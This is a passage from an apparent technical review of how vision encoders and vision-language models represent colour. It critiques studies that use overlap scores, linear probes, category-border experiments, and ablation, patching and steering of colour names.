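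They then drew a circle around the reference, with a radius twice the ellipse's longer half-axis, and sampled 500 colours within it, 250 inside the human region and 250 outside. Each colour filled an image. They computed the cosine similarity between its embedding and the reference's, and took the 250 most similar colours as the model's region. The score is the overlap between the two regions:

IoU = |G ∩ P| / |G ∪ P|

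G is the set of sampled colours in the human region, and P is the set of those in the model's region. The numerator counts the colours in both sets, and the denominator counts those in at least one. The score, called intersection over union, is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have no colours in common.

Because the model's region always has 250 colours, this score measures the region's shape but not the model's sensitivity. A model that needed differences ten times as large as people need to tell colours apart would score no lower, provided its regions had the right shape.

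The best encoder, AIM-v2, averaged about 0.22. Self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels or captions, did best on the whole. Encoders trained with language ranked both at the top and at the bottom. VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014, did about as well as much larger and newer models. Blues fitted worst in nearly all the encoders, especially at high chroma. Ehab and colleagues conclude that human-like sensitivity to colour does not emerge naturally from current training.

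### What does a score of 0.22 mean?

If the procedure worked as described, choosing colours at random would score higher than every encoder. A random 250 of the 500 colours would include about 125 from the human region. The random set and the human region together would contain about 375 colours, so the score would be 125/375, or 0.33. A score of 0.22 means only about 90 of the model's 250 colours were in the human region.

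An encoder seems very unlikely to do so badly, because the colours closest to the reference all lie inside the human region and encoders generally give nearby colours similar embeddings. Even plain distance in CIELAB, which ignores the shape of the human region, would score about 0.85 if that region were twice as long as it is wide.

The problem may lie in the sampling. Ehab and colleagues say they sampled the circle uniformly, but the circle has at least four times the area of the ellipse, so uniform sampling would put at most a quarter of the colours inside the human region, not half. For an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, about 62 colours would fall inside. If they still took the model's 250 most similar colours, even a perfect model would score low.

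| Way of choosing the 250 colours | Score with 250 colours inside the human region | Score with about 62 inside |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| By plain CIELAB distance | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Perfect agreement with people | 1.00 | 0.25 |

In the last column, 0.22 would be close to the maximum. Rounder regions would raise both limits, to 0.20 for random choice and 0.50 for perfect agreement, so an average of 0.22 across many regions could still reflect a middling fit. This reading would also explain the remark in the paper that the smaller human regions at low chroma make high scores geometrically easier. Region size should make no difference with two equal sets of 250, but the regions at low chroma also tend to be rounder, which would raise the scores under uniform sampling.

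This explanation is a guess. A sorting mistake that selected the 250 least similar colours would also produce scores below 0.33 and put the better encoders at the bottom of the ranking. The paper reports no chance level and doesn't link to any code, so readers can't tell which explanation is right, if either is. Until someone reruns the test with a random baseline, a score of 0.22 is not evidence that encoders lack human-like sensitivity.

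The ranking would probably hold despite the sampling problem, which affects all the encoders alike, but it would not hold if the selection were reversed. The advantage of self-supervised training is also uncertain because the paper lists 40 supervised encoders and only six self-supervised ones. Ehab and colleagues also cite the Perception Encoder as an example of self-supervised training in their text, but their list classes it as language-based, like AIM-v2.

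One self-supervised model, DINOv2, has some independent support. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used nine kinds of test to compare how 45 encoders and people respond to contrast, and DINOv2 resembled people most closely. In general, though, the encoders were less sensitive than people to low contrast, and their responses varied irregularly with the fineness of the pattern.

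Ehab and colleagues also mapped similarity around each reference, and these maps are more informative than the scores. The region of similar colours was usually stretched in one direction, which varied with hue and often followed the long axis of the human ellipse. This was clearest in DINOv2 and the Perception Encoder, while OpenCLIP's maps were smoother and more diffuse. However, CIELAB is a curved transformation of RGB, so plain RGB distance would also look stretched on these maps, in directions that change with hue. Without an RGB baseline, we can't tell from the maps how much of the pattern the encoders learnt.

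The poor results for blue may also come from the conversion between colour spaces. Ehab and colleagues defined their colours in CIELAB and then converted them to sRGB, the standard form of RGB, which can't represent every CIELAB colour. At a lightness of 50, which they appear to have used, the most vivid sRGB colour directly along CIELAB's blue axis has a chroma of about 47, so references at chroma 60 and 80 in that direction would be out of range. Software usually clips such colours to the nearest allowed RGB values, which can turn several different blues into the same one, and no encoder could then tell them apart. The paper doesn't explain how its conversion handled out-of-range colours.

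### Asking models whether two colours differ

Vision-language models can be asked to compare colours, much as people are. Nam, Moon and colleagues (2024) did this with two open models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, in *VLM's Eye Examination*. They fine-tuned the models on questions about whether two colours were the same, so that the models could follow the test. They then paired three reference colours (pure red, green and blue) with 50,000 colours from the HSV colour wheel, and recorded the probability of "yes" relative to "no" for each pair. The sum of these values over the wheel is larger when the model confuses the reference colour with more colours.

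Both models were least sensitive to colour differences around green and most sensitive around red. Nam and colleagues contrast this with people, whose eyes respond most strongly to medium wavelengths. That response is sensitivity to light, which makes green look bright but doesn't imply that people are good at telling greens apart.

Judging by CIEDE2000, people should also confuse more of this wheel with green than with red, much as the models do. Moving ten degrees of hue from pure green changes the colour by at most about 1.2 units, while the same move from pure red changes it by at least 2.6. Nam and colleagues trace the models' weakness to their image encoders, where similarities to green followed a different pattern from those to red and blue. That is plausible, but they didn't alter the encoder to see whether the answers changed.

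*Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception* (2026) compares several distance formulas using Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B. These models receive exact RGB values, so in principle they could detect a difference of a single step in one channel. In over 68,000 trials, the models had to find the odd one out, say whether two colours were the same or different, or match colours in groups of three. In some trials the colours varied only in hue and saturation, and in others they also varied in lightness.

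For both models and all three tasks, CIEDE2000 predicted performance better than distances in sRGB, in linear RGB (which is proportional to the amount of light) or in XYZ, an older standard space based on how people match colours. When lightness was fixed, the CIEDE2000 distance between two colours was enough to predict the models' sensitivity, and the remaining errors had no systematic pattern. When lightness varied, the models departed from CIEDE2000 in ways that depended on the direction of the change.

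The experimenters conclude that the models have inherited the colour space of the people who produced their training data. The results are good evidence that the models' answers follow human colour differences more closely than differences in raw pixel values. They are weaker evidence of inheritance, because the statistics of natural images might lead both people and models to similar sensitivities. CIEDE2000 also only summarises human judgements, so a more direct test would give the models the same odd-one-out trials as the eight participants above and compare the two sets of errors pair by pair.

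### How both results could hold

Even if a corrected version of Ehab and colleagues' test still found a poor fit, it would not contradict the results for Gemini and Qwen, because the two studies use CIEDE2000 in different ways to represent human colour perception.

The tests on Gemini and Qwen compare how well several formulas predict a model's answers. CIEDE2000 could beat the others by a wide margin and still leave much unexplained, because the others were raw RGB distances and XYZ, which weren't designed to match perceived differences. It could also predict which pairs are hardest for a model even if the model needs far larger differences than a person does. The overlap score measures whether a model's region has the same shape as a particular human region, and even the best available formula can get the shape of individual regions wrong.

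The two studies also examine different parts of a model. Ehab and colleagues used the cosine similarity of an encoder's embeddings, which gives every direction in the embedding space a fixed weight. The layers that follow an encoder can weight those directions differently. If blues differ along a direction that contributes little to the cosine, a language model can still learn to rely on that direction. For the same reason, two models with different cosine similarities can give identical colour names.

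Some evidence suggests that the fit changes inside a model. In Qwen3-VL, distances in sRGB fitted the patch embeddings, the first numbers the network computes from each small square of the picture, with an R² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. CIEDE2000 fitted them with an R² of only 0.46. The model's answers followed CIEDE2000 better, so the change must happen later, in the rest of the image encoder, the connector or the language model. Ehab and colleagues tested encoders without a language model attached, and their study has no model in common with the Qwen3-VL study, so it isn't known whether a model can contain an encoder with poorly shaped regions and still give answers that follow CIEDE2000.

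## What do trained probes show about categories inside a model?

A linear probe can pick out colour distinctions that cosine similarity misses, because it learns its own weight for each direction in an embedding. A researcher trains it on the embeddings of a frozen model, meaning one whose own weights no longer change. The probe gives each possible answer k the same kind of score as before, s(k, x) = w(k) · φ(x) + b(k), and turns the scores into probabilities:

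p(k | x) = e^s(k, x) / Σ e^s(j, x), summed over all answers j

Training adjusts only the weights w(k) and the constants b(k). With embeddings of 768 numbers and ten colour words, the probe has 7,690 adjustable values, compared with tens of millions in a typical encoder. Researchers keep the probe small because a large network could learn colour categories from any embedding that preserved the RGB values, so its success would not show whether the encoder itself represents those categories.

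Even a small probe can separate some colours without using the model's representations. Given raw RGB values, it can tell a vivid green from a vivid blue by checking whether the green value is higher than the blue value. A probe's score therefore means little unless we know how well a probe trained on raw pixel values does on the same test.

Probes are most useful for vision-only encoders, which have no colour words. Training a probe on human names for all the Munsell chips gives it the human boundaries, so a high score would show only that the embeddings can be divided along those boundaries. More informative experiments train the probe on a few colours, or on a task without colour names, and examine how it treats what it wasn't trained on.

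### Do the borders follow the training colours?

Jelmer de Vries, Arash Akbarinia and two colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* (2022). They took ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 object classes, and froze its weights. They then trained new final layers on narrow bands of hue, which together covered a fifth of the hue circle, and tested them on the hues in between. They used four to nine bands, with 150 slightly different positions for each number of bands, which made 900 new final layers.

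Suppose two neighbouring bands lie at hues of 0 and 60 degrees. If the network represents hue smoothly, the border between them should fall near 30 degrees, and moving the bands to 20 and 80 should move the border to about 50. If the network already divides hues into groups, with a break at 40 degrees, the border should stay near 40 in both cases. Across the 900 runs, the borders clustered in about seven places.

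The borders moved somewhat between runs. The researchers measured this by finding the sideways shift that best lined up the answers from each pair of runs. Fixed borders need almost no shift, while borders that follow the bands need shifts of many sizes. The distribution of shifts overlapped by 74 per cent with that of a network trained directly on the seven categories, and by 48 per cent with a simulation in which the borders always followed the bands. It differed significantly from both, so the network's colour space seems to be partly divided and partly smooth, but closer to divided.

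A second method searched for the best borders without using those found by the first. It began with 100 random sets of seven borders. For each set, a new final layer was trained briefly to treat colours just inside two neighbouring borders as one class, which should be easiest when no real boundary lies between those colours. The most successful sets supplied the borders for the next generation. After 40 generations, the borders were close to those from the first method, except between green and turquoise.

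Ten people, two of them co-authors of the study, did a version of the first experiment. They saw a coloured ring and tapped whichever of seven coloured discs looked most similar, while the hues of the discs shifted from trial to trial. The borders between their colour categories also tended to stay in the same place. Both the people and the network had narrow categories between red and yellow and a broad one at green. However, the study's only significance test on the human data showed that the people agreed with one another, and the study gives no figure for how closely the network's borders match theirs.

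### What the reviewers doubted

The first version of *Emergent color categorization* had no human data. In the published reviews, eLife's reviewers asked for a comparison with people and raised several other doubts. One reviewer suspected that the categories were already present in the colour space and had little to do with recognising objects.

The choice of hues gives some support to that suspicion. The hues came from HSV at full saturation and brightness, which follows a path along the edges of the cube of RGB values. The path turns a corner at red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta, and luminance rises and falls along it. A corner or a change in luminance could produce a border even if training contributed nothing.

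De Vries and colleagues added several checks in response. When they made luminance useless as a clue, by adding grey words of random brightness and varying the background, the borders moved a little but kept the same overall pattern. When they took the hues from a smooth circle through RGB space, the borders became noisier, but adding the grey words restored the original borders.

They also tested networks with other kinds of training. A ResNet-18 trained on the same pictures to tell natural scenes from man-made ones did not divide the hue circle as people do. This is good evidence that the colour space alone doesn't produce the seven categories, although telling two kinds of scene apart may require little information about colour. Another network, trained on pictures whose hues had been shifted at random, also lacked stable borders. This is weaker evidence, because such training teaches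 a network to ignore hue and so would also remove any structure that came from the colour space. A network with random weights still showed a slight tendency towards fixed borders, though its results were noisy.

The photographs are probably part of the explanation. The researchers took the most vivid pixels from about half a million ImageNet pictures and grouped their hues into seven clusters. Many of the borders between clusters fell near the network's colour borders. Learning to recognise objects may matter mainly because it makes a network keep divisions already in the pictures.

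Another reviewer pointed out that every test depended on retraining the last layer, and hoped for more direct evidence. The revision did not really provide it, because the new tests on networks also train new layers. The new test that comes closest used 14 kinds of simple drawing, such as strawberries and sailboats, each filled with a colour from a narrow band. A new final layer learnt to recognise them. It usually still recognised a drawing when the colour changed within a category, but did much worse when the colour crossed a category border. This shows that the frozen layers arrange colour in a way that affects what a new layer learns, but not that the original network relied on the categories to recognise photographs.

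A third reviewer asked whether object labels are part of language. ImageNet separates lemons from oranges because people do, so human words partly guide a network trained on it, even if its training includes no colour words. De Vries and colleagues replied that the network never has to communicate about colour, and they toned down their claims about language. The reply is fair, but object labels still reflect how people divide up the world, so a network trained on them is not a perfect example of vision without language.

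### A probe trained without colour categories

Akbarinia (2025), in *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, trained a probe without using colour categories. The probe receives a frozen network's embeddings of four pictures, each showing the same shape on a plain grey background. Three are identical, and the probe learns to pick out the fourth, which has a different colour. The colours are chosen at random from the whole RGB range, so nothing in the training marks a boundary between colour categories.

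The test then shows the probe four pictures. Two have the colour of a Munsell chip, and the other two have the focal colours of two categories, such as red and pink. If the probe picks the pink picture as the odd one out, the chip counts as red, because the probe has grouped the red picture with the two in the chip's colour. Eight categories make 28 pairs. Akbarinia ran each pair with 2,904 shapes and with the focal colours in both positions, for a total of 162,624 trials per chip. The chip is assigned to the category that wins most often. In an example on the study's project page, *Categorical Colour Perception in artificial networks*, orange won 95 per cent of its trials.

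The paper describes feeding the four embeddings side by side into a linear classifier, but that can't be the whole procedure. A linear score adds up a separate contribution from each picture, so a classifier that picks out a red picture among three green ones because red scores higher must fail on a green picture among three red ones. The probe worked, wrongly picking the chip's own colour in only about 2 per cent of trials, so the software presumably compares the pictures first, for instance by subtracting one embedding from another.

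The human reference combines Berlin and Kay's data with those of Sturges and Whitfield, and covers eight categories: pink, red, orange, brown, yellow, green, blue and purple. The two studies together assign 209 of the 320 coloured chips to one of these. The reference leaves out the other 111, which probably include many of the chips near the boundaries between categories.

Akbarinia first compared a convolutional network (ResNet50) with a vision transformer (ViT-B/32). Each came in two versions, one trained to classify ImageNet objects and the other a CLIP image encoder. CLIP could also name the chips, using its text encoder to choose among eight phrases such as "This is a red shape".

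| System | Agreement with people on 209 chips |
|---|---|
| Nearest category centre in RGB | 68% |
| Best ImageNet network | 76% |
| Best vision layer of a CLIP network | 89% |
| CLIP with its text side | 95% |
| Benavente model, fitted to human data | about 92% |
| NICE model, fitted to human data | about 98% |

The CLIP results are impressive because CLIP comes close to models that researchers fitted to human colour names. The ImageNet result is less impressive. The RGB baseline takes the average colour of the chips in each human category and assigns every chip to the nearest average. It scores 68 per cent with no training on pictures, and the ImageNet ResNet50 does no better. The 76 per cent score must therefore come from the vision transformer, whose lead over the baseline is about 17 chips. Distances in five other colour spaces, including CIELAB, gave similar results to RGB, with errors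 of about 30 per cent.

According to the paper's abstract, vision networks predict about 80 per cent of the human data, and vision-language models account for the rest. The project page gives 85 per cent for vision networks. Most of this agreement can be obtained from the pixel values, so neither figure measures the share of human colour categories that vision training explains.

Akbarinia defends the networks by counting only answers that meet a 90 per cent confidence threshold. The RGB baseline's score then fell to a third, while the networks' scores hardly changed. This suggests that the networks separate the categories more decisively, but it isn't clear how to compare a simple distance rule's confidence with a network's. A network's confidence presumably reflects how often it chooses a category across shapes, and a probe that always chose the slightly nearer focal colour would have very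 high confidence even in a perfectly smooth colour space.

The test also gives every network the eight human focal colours in advance and assigns each chip to one of them, so any colour space would divide into eight regions. The scores can therefore show whether those regions match human categories, but not whether a network would form eight categories unprompted. The shifting-band experiment tests that better, although its hue circle contains no browns or pale pinks, so Akbarinia's chips allow a fuller comparison with people.

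### How much does language add?

The 13-point gap between the best CLIP vision layer and the best ImageNet network is harder to dismiss than the ImageNet network's lead over the baseline. Both scores come from the same probe, and the test uses no words. Akbarinia concludes that language shapes colour categories as they develop, but that their final form is independent of it. Language does seem to shape the categories in CLIP, since training with captions probably changes how its image encoder arranges colours. But CLIP's training pictures also differ from ImageNet's, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the captions.

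The further six points from the text side are weaker evidence, because that test differs from the probe in more than its use of words. The text test compares a chip with all eight phrases at once, whereas the probe makes a series of comparisons between focal colours. The text side did separate pink from purple in a picture of a rainbow, where a middle layer of an example network had wrongly classified almost all the pinks as purple.

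Gokan and Shapiro (2026), in *Alignment and Refinement*, studied the effect of language without using a probe. They measured how strongly the layers of 21 networks, some trained on images alone and others on images and language, responded to small changes of hue in patches of equal luminance. They report that language strengthens minor distinctions that networks already make without it, and does not create new ones. This fits the idea that captions sharpen structure learnt from images, but their conference abstract gives no figures for the size of the effect.

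### Which layer holds the categories?

Akbarinia probed six layers in each network. The first layer showed no human-like categories in any network, and in the rainbow picture an early layer grouped some of the blues with red and brown. Agreement with people usually peaked in the early-middle layers and then fell, quickly in the vision-only networks and more gently in CLIP. It was never highest in the last layer. The same general pattern appeared in 24 more networks, each trained on a different visual task. Akbarinia's explanation is that early layers need fine colour detail, while late ones can identify an apple by its shape.

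De Vries and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result with ResNet-18. They attached new classifiers at several depths and found similar colour categories at all of them, including the first layer. Some borders, such as the one between cyan and blue, grew stronger in later layers. Akbarinia worked on both studies, and the networks belong to the same family.

The most likely explanation is that the two probes measure different things. One tests for borders that stay fixed on a circle of vivid hues, wherever those borders fall. The other tests for agreement with eight human categories, two of which, brown and pink, depend largely on lightness and saturation. An early layer could have stable hue borders and still confuse brown with orange or green. Gokan and Shapiro's result for first layers is consistent with this, since they found categories centred on cyan, magenta and yellow, of which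 only yellow is a basic colour term in English. A claim that categories appear at a certain depth is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the test used.

### Different winners from similar contests

The conflict test gives Akbarinia an eight-by-eight table for each chip, showing how often each focal colour beat each of the others. Choosing a single winner discards most of this information, and two networks with similar tables can still put the chip in different categories.

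Akbarinia compared the tables by computing their Spearman correlation for each chip and averaging the results. The average was 0.63 (standard deviation 0.12) over all pairs of layers in the two ImageNet and two CLIP networks, and 0.72 for layers within a single network. Over all pairs, the winning categories matched for 54 per cent of the chips (standard deviation 18 points). From this, Akbarinia concludes that the continuous representations are considerably more alike than the categories.

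That comparison doesn't work, because a correlation and a percentage of matches have no common scale. Unrelated networks that chose at random among eight equally common categories would match on 12.5 per cent of chips. Unrelated tables would have a correlation of about 0 if the calculation left out the diagonal, which is zero in every table because no colour competes against itself. If the calculation included the diagonal, and all the other entries were unrelated and free of ties, the correlation would be about 0.33. The paper doesn't state whether the calculation included the diagonal.

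A simpler example with invented rankings shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose two networks rank the eight categories for a bluish-green chip. If one puts green first and blue second, and the other swaps those two but is otherwise identical, their top categories differ but the Spearman correlation is 0.98. If both put green first but rank the other seven in opposite orders, their top categories match but the correlation is −0.33.

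In the first case, models with similar internal representations can name colours differently. Invertible matrices raise the reverse problem, because very different arrangements can produce identical names. Near a boundary between colour categories, a tiny difference inside a model is enough to change the word, so a model that says "green" where people say "blue" may represent the colour very much as they do. It remains unclear how similar the networks in this study are to one another, since a correlation of 0.63 is only moderate.

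Akbarinia also compared the networks with people, using one scale throughout. The human data record how consistently British and German adults use each colour name. The two groups correlated at 0.67. CLIP's text side correlated with people at 0.65 and its vision layers at up to 0.63, but the vision-only ImageNet networks reached only 0.35. On this evidence, CLIP grades colours much as people do, whereas the vision-only networks match people much less closely, even when they don't have to choose a single category.

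### Reading yellow from a grey banana

People also link colour categories to objects, and know that bananas are typically yellow even in a black-and-white photograph. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, tested whether a probe can recover an object's typical colour from a picture that contains no colour. They collected up to five pictures of each of 708 kinds of object, with one of ten typical colours for each kind, mostly from the database Wikidata. They converted the pictures to grey and evened out the brightness, so that a probe couldn't learn that pale objects tend to be white.

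The probe was trained on four-fifths of the kinds of object and tested on the rest. It might have trained on lemons and daffodils but not bananas, for example, so it couldn't memorise that bananas are yellow. Across five encoders trained in different ways, the probe gave the right colour for 40 to 44 per cent of the objects at the best layer. Always answering "white", the most common colour, would be right for 14 per cent. With the original colour pictures, the scores were 33 to 40 percentage points higher.

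Chen and colleagues checked that the conversion had removed the colour by using photographs of objects that other researchers had recoloured, such as a blue strawberry. A probe could not recover the false colour from the grey versions much better than chance, but it could recover the typical colour about as well as from the original photographs. Brightness had helped a little, since evening it out lowered the accuracy of four versions of DINOv2 by between 4 and 5 points each. The largest of these versions did best, at 48 per cent.

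The signal seems to come mostly from recognising the object. Typical colours tended to be easier to read from layers where objects were easier to identify. Chen and colleagues also trained a second probe to name the object. In about 55 to 65 per cent of cases in the later layers of four encoders, the colour probe gave the typical colour of the object the second probe had named, whether or not that name was correct.

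This is good evidence that the encoders hold information from which typical colour can be worked out, but it is less clear that they hold anything like the thought that bananas are yellow. Similar things often have similar colours, so a probe could do fairly well by learning that fruit is often yellow or red and that leafy plants are green. The probe would then have learnt part of the association from its training labels. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the colour signal is independent of object identity, and they treat the link between the two as part of what they measure.

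### Readable information may go unused

The same study shows that a failed probe doesn't prove that information is missing. Molmo and mPLUG-Owl are vision-language models built on CLIP encoders, and training them to answer in words changed those encoders. In mPLUG-Owl, the probe's accuracy at naming objects from grey pictures fell from 64 to 7 per cent, and for typical colours it fell from 43 to 31. Most of the lost accuracy returned later in the model. For objects, the main recovery came at the connector, before the language model, so the information must still have been in the encoder, in a form that a linear probe couldn't read. In PaliGemma, which uses a SigLIP encoder, the scores hardly changed.

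A probe's success is also hard to interpret, because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues asked the three models for the typical colour of the object in each grey picture, and compared the answers with what a probe could detect inside the language model for the same pictures.

| Typical colour from grey pictures | Molmo | mPLUG-Owl | PaliGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
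| Best probe inside the language model | 42.7% | 40.6% | 43.2% |
| Model's own answer | 44.5% | 25.6% | 4.1% |

PaliGemma has the highest probe score, 43 per cent, but almost never gives the right answer, so the score does not predict what this model will say. This may be partly because PaliGemma handles the question badly, since the models could reply with any word while the probe chose among ten.

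Molmo's two scores nearly agree, but that doesn't show that its answers depend on the information the probe detected. The model might recognise a banana and answer from what its language model learnt about bananas from text. If an embedding had just two numbers, and the first separated blue from green but the later layers used only the second, a probe would tell blue from green perfectly, yet changing the first number wouldn't change any answer. To find out whether a model uses a colour distinction, a researcher has to change it inside the model and see whether the output changes.

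## What happens to colour names when a model's internals are changed?

An intervention can show whether a model uses a colour distinction that a probe has found. The researcher changes some of the numbers inside the model, keeps the picture and the question the same, and checks whether the colour name changes. If it does, those numbers helped produce the name. Changing only the picture is a weaker test, because a new picture alters nearly everything inside the model at once.

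### Silencing, replacing and steering

Silencing, or ablation, tests whether a model needs a particular part, such as a unit (a single number in a layer, whose value depends on the input). The researcher shows the model a green patch and notes the name it gives. She then shows it the same patch again with one unit set to zero, and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the model no longer answers "green", it needed that unit to call this patch green.

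If setting a unit to zero leaves the colour name unchanged, the result is harder to interpret than a changed name, because other units may carry the same information. But the unit may never be zero on real pictures, so a changed name could come from general disruption and have little to do with colour.

Activation patching tests whether the activity in one part of a model is enough to produce a colour name. The researcher runs the model on a green patch and stores the activity at one point in the network, then runs it on a blue patch and overwrites the activity at that point with the stored values. If the model now answers "green", the stored activity was enough to change the name. The inserted values are at least ones that the model produces for a real picture.

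Steering changes an embedding along a chosen direction. A simple way to find a direction from green to blue is to average the embeddings of many blue pictures and subtract the average for green ones. The researcher adds a multiple of this difference to the embedding of a green patch, then runs the rest of the model. Because the change can be made gradually, steering is the most useful of these methods for studying boundaries, but a large enough change can produce embeddings unlike those of any picture.

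### Units that respond to colour

Networks contain units that respond strongly to particular colours, but these units may not be the network's colour categories. *Much Easier Said Than Done* reports that silencing highly selective units reduces performance only slightly, and only in some cases, although linear probes identify them as the most important units.

*A Critical Analysis of Color Neurons in Vision Models*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, sets a higher standard for claims about single units. An interpretation must meet all of its criteria of completeness, falsifiability and relevance. The abstract doesn't define these, but presumably the description has to cover the whole range of the unit's responses, make predictions that could fail, and concern something that affects the network's output. The tests combined silencing units, using artificial pictures with controlled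 colours, sorting natural images, and changing the input.

Five units passed, across a convolutional network (ResNet50) and two vision transformers (ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32). Some respond more to one region of the spectrum, some respond less, and some respond to two separate regions. This is good evidence that researchers can understand a few colour units properly, but much weaker evidence about how the networks represent colour in general, because such networks have thousands of units.

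The abstract also gives no effect sizes and doesn't mention colour names. A unit could matter a great deal to the network without matching any human colour category, for example if it responded to the part of the spectrum from mid-green to mid-blue.

### When the picture and memory disagree

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, used both silencing and replacement on a task where the output is a colour name. They tested five vision-language models on 467 pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. They asked either what colour the strawberry in the picture was or what colour a strawberry usually is. The models were much less accurate on the second question when the picture contradicted the right answer, scoring between 18 and 56 per cent, because they often named the colour in the picture.

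For the main analysis, the researchers kept only the pictures on which a model answered both questions correctly, between 73 and 212 per model. They ran the model with each question, swapped the activity of one component between the two runs, and measured the effect by

R = (Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_source − Δ_target)

Δ is the model's score for "red" minus its score for "blue". The swap puts activity from the source run into the target run, and Δ_patched is the target run's Δ afterwards. R is 0 if the swap leaves Δ unchanged and 1 if it makes the target run's Δ equal to the source run's.

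Suppose Δ is −4 when the question is about the picture, so the model answers "blue", and +2 when it is about strawberries in general, so the model answers "red". If moving a component's activity from the first run into the second lowers Δ from +2 to −1, R is 0.5 and the answer changes to "blue". If moving it the other way raises Δ from −4 to −1, R is again 0.5, but the answer is still "blue". Whether the answer changes therefore depends partly on how close the model already was to changing it.

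The components that mattered most were attention heads, the parts of a layer that select which earlier information to use. Only 2.5 to 4.8 per cent of the heads in each model had a marked effect. Lietzow and colleagues then silenced the group of heads that helped to carry the answer. This switched 68 to 96 per cent of the answers given from memory to the colour in the picture, but changed only 0.8 to 7.5 per cent of the answers about the picture. The researchers conclude that the models give the colour in the picture by default and need these heads to override it. Part of the difference may arise because the models often failed to answer from memory, so the answers they did get right were probably easier to overturn.

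The heads were also found by comparing two questions about the same picture, which tends to find the parts that respond to the question. To look for parts that read colour from the picture, the researchers kept the question the same and swapped activity between the original and recoloured pictures. Silencing the heads found this way changed between 1.8 and 40.6 per cent of the answers about the picture, depending on the model. So naming a seen colour depends on particular late heads in some models and hardly at all in others.

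Silencing one head at a time can also mislead. In Qwen-VL 7B, silencing the whole group of heads changed many answers, but 85.5 per cent of those did not change when any single head was silenced alone.

The study gives little evidence about where a model keeps its colour categories. The researchers found most of the same heads when they tested a wider range of conflicts, including some unrelated to colour, such as a snowplough clearing sand. These heads seem to have a general role in settling conflicts between what the model sees and what it remembers. The swaps also exchanged clearly different colours, so they don't show where the boundary between two colour names lies.

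### Making a red rose blue

In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) steered colour in three open models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. They changed the embeddings, lists of numbers for different parts of the picture, that the connector passes to the language model.

The researchers first needed a direction, or concept vector, for each of six colours. To find the direction for red, one method averages the embeddings of synthetic pictures of a single red shape, subtracts the average over such pictures in all the colours, and scales the result to length one. Another trains a probe to detect whether a picture contains red and uses the probe's weights as the direction. A variant of the probe method keeps only the main directions along which the different probes' weights vary.

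To turn red into blue, they changed every embedding h in the sequence to

h′ = h − (h · a) a + (h · b₀) b, with b₀ = a

where a is the direction for red and b the direction for blue. In words, the formula measures how much red the embedding contains, removes that amount, and adds the same amount of blue. Parts of the picture with little red in them hardly change.

If a is (1, 0), b is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (3, 1), the red component of h is 3 and the new embedding is (1.8, 3.4). The new embedding still has a red component of 1.8 because a and b are not perpendicular; if they were, it would be 0.

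When the researchers applied this to a photograph of a red rose, Qwen described the flower as blue, and its text was otherwise fluent and on topic. They then tested 60 photographs whose colour the model had named correctly, ten for each of six colours, and steered each photograph towards the other five colours. A trial counted as a success if the model named the new colour.

| Source of the direction | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
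|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Probe, main directions only | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Average of embeddings | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

The bottom row is strong evidence that these models' colour names depend on a signal in the connector's output. The directions came from synthetic shapes with a single RGB value per colour, but they also worked on photographs with shadows and varied shades.

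The probes detected colours in new synthetic pictures with at least 99.6 per cent accuracy in all three models. But in Qwen and Gemma, changing the internals along the probes' directions almost never changed the colour name. Savietto and colleagues think the probes found shortcuts that separate the colours but don't match what the models use.

The size of the edit could also be responsible. The formula moves an embedding only as far as its own component along the source direction. If a probe had found a direction along which embeddings hardly vary, the edit would be tiny even if the direction was a good one. The experiment didn't vary the strength of the edit, so it can't separate the two explanations.

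A second test steered combinations of colour and shape, such as turning a red square into a blue triangle in a picture with several shapes. An edit succeeded if the model stopped reporting the first object, started reporting the second, and still reported a third that the edit was not meant to change. Steering with averages succeeded 78.1 per cent of the time in Qwen, 75.3 in Gemma and 35.9 in InternVL, while steering with the standard probes succeeded 0 to 2 per cent of the time. In Qwen, a cruder probe was worse than the standard one at detecting the objects (88.3 per cent against 99.9) but much better for steering (53.5 per cent against 0). A probe's accuracy therefore seems a poor guide to whether its direction affects the output.

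None of this shows that the models divide colours into categories. The six colours are far apart, and the edit replaces one of them completely, so it would work just as well in a model whose colour space varied smoothly, with no groups.

### Does overlap between colours cause mistakes?

Savietto and colleagues also computed directions for 100 hues around the HSV colour wheel. The directions form a closed loop, with the greens bunched together. The researchers interpret the bunching as a sign that language has distorted the arrangement, but in their conclusions they leave open whether the language model is the cause.

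A simpler possibility is that the models track perceived colour difference and have no colour categories. They would still bunch the greens, because neighbouring greens on this wheel are also hard for people to tell apart, judging by CIEDE2000. The three models' maps correlate with one another at 0.93 or more, but the researchers didn't compare them with a human map.

They then tested whether overlap between directions predicts errors. A model saw 2 to 40 coloured shapes and had to say whether they included a target, such as a purple heart. For each picture, they took the highest cosine similarity between the target's direction and the direction for any other shape present. Accuracy fell as this similarity rose, with correlations of −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was there and −0.69 to −0.88 when it was not. When overlap was high, the models more often missed targets that were present and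 reported ones that were absent.

The researchers observed this relationship but didn't change the overlap to see whether the errors changed too. They also grouped the trials by similarity before correlating, which averages out much of the noise and makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single pictures. Two shapes have similar directions mainly when they share a colour or a form, so the result may show little more than that a purple heart is hard to find among purple stars and red hearts.

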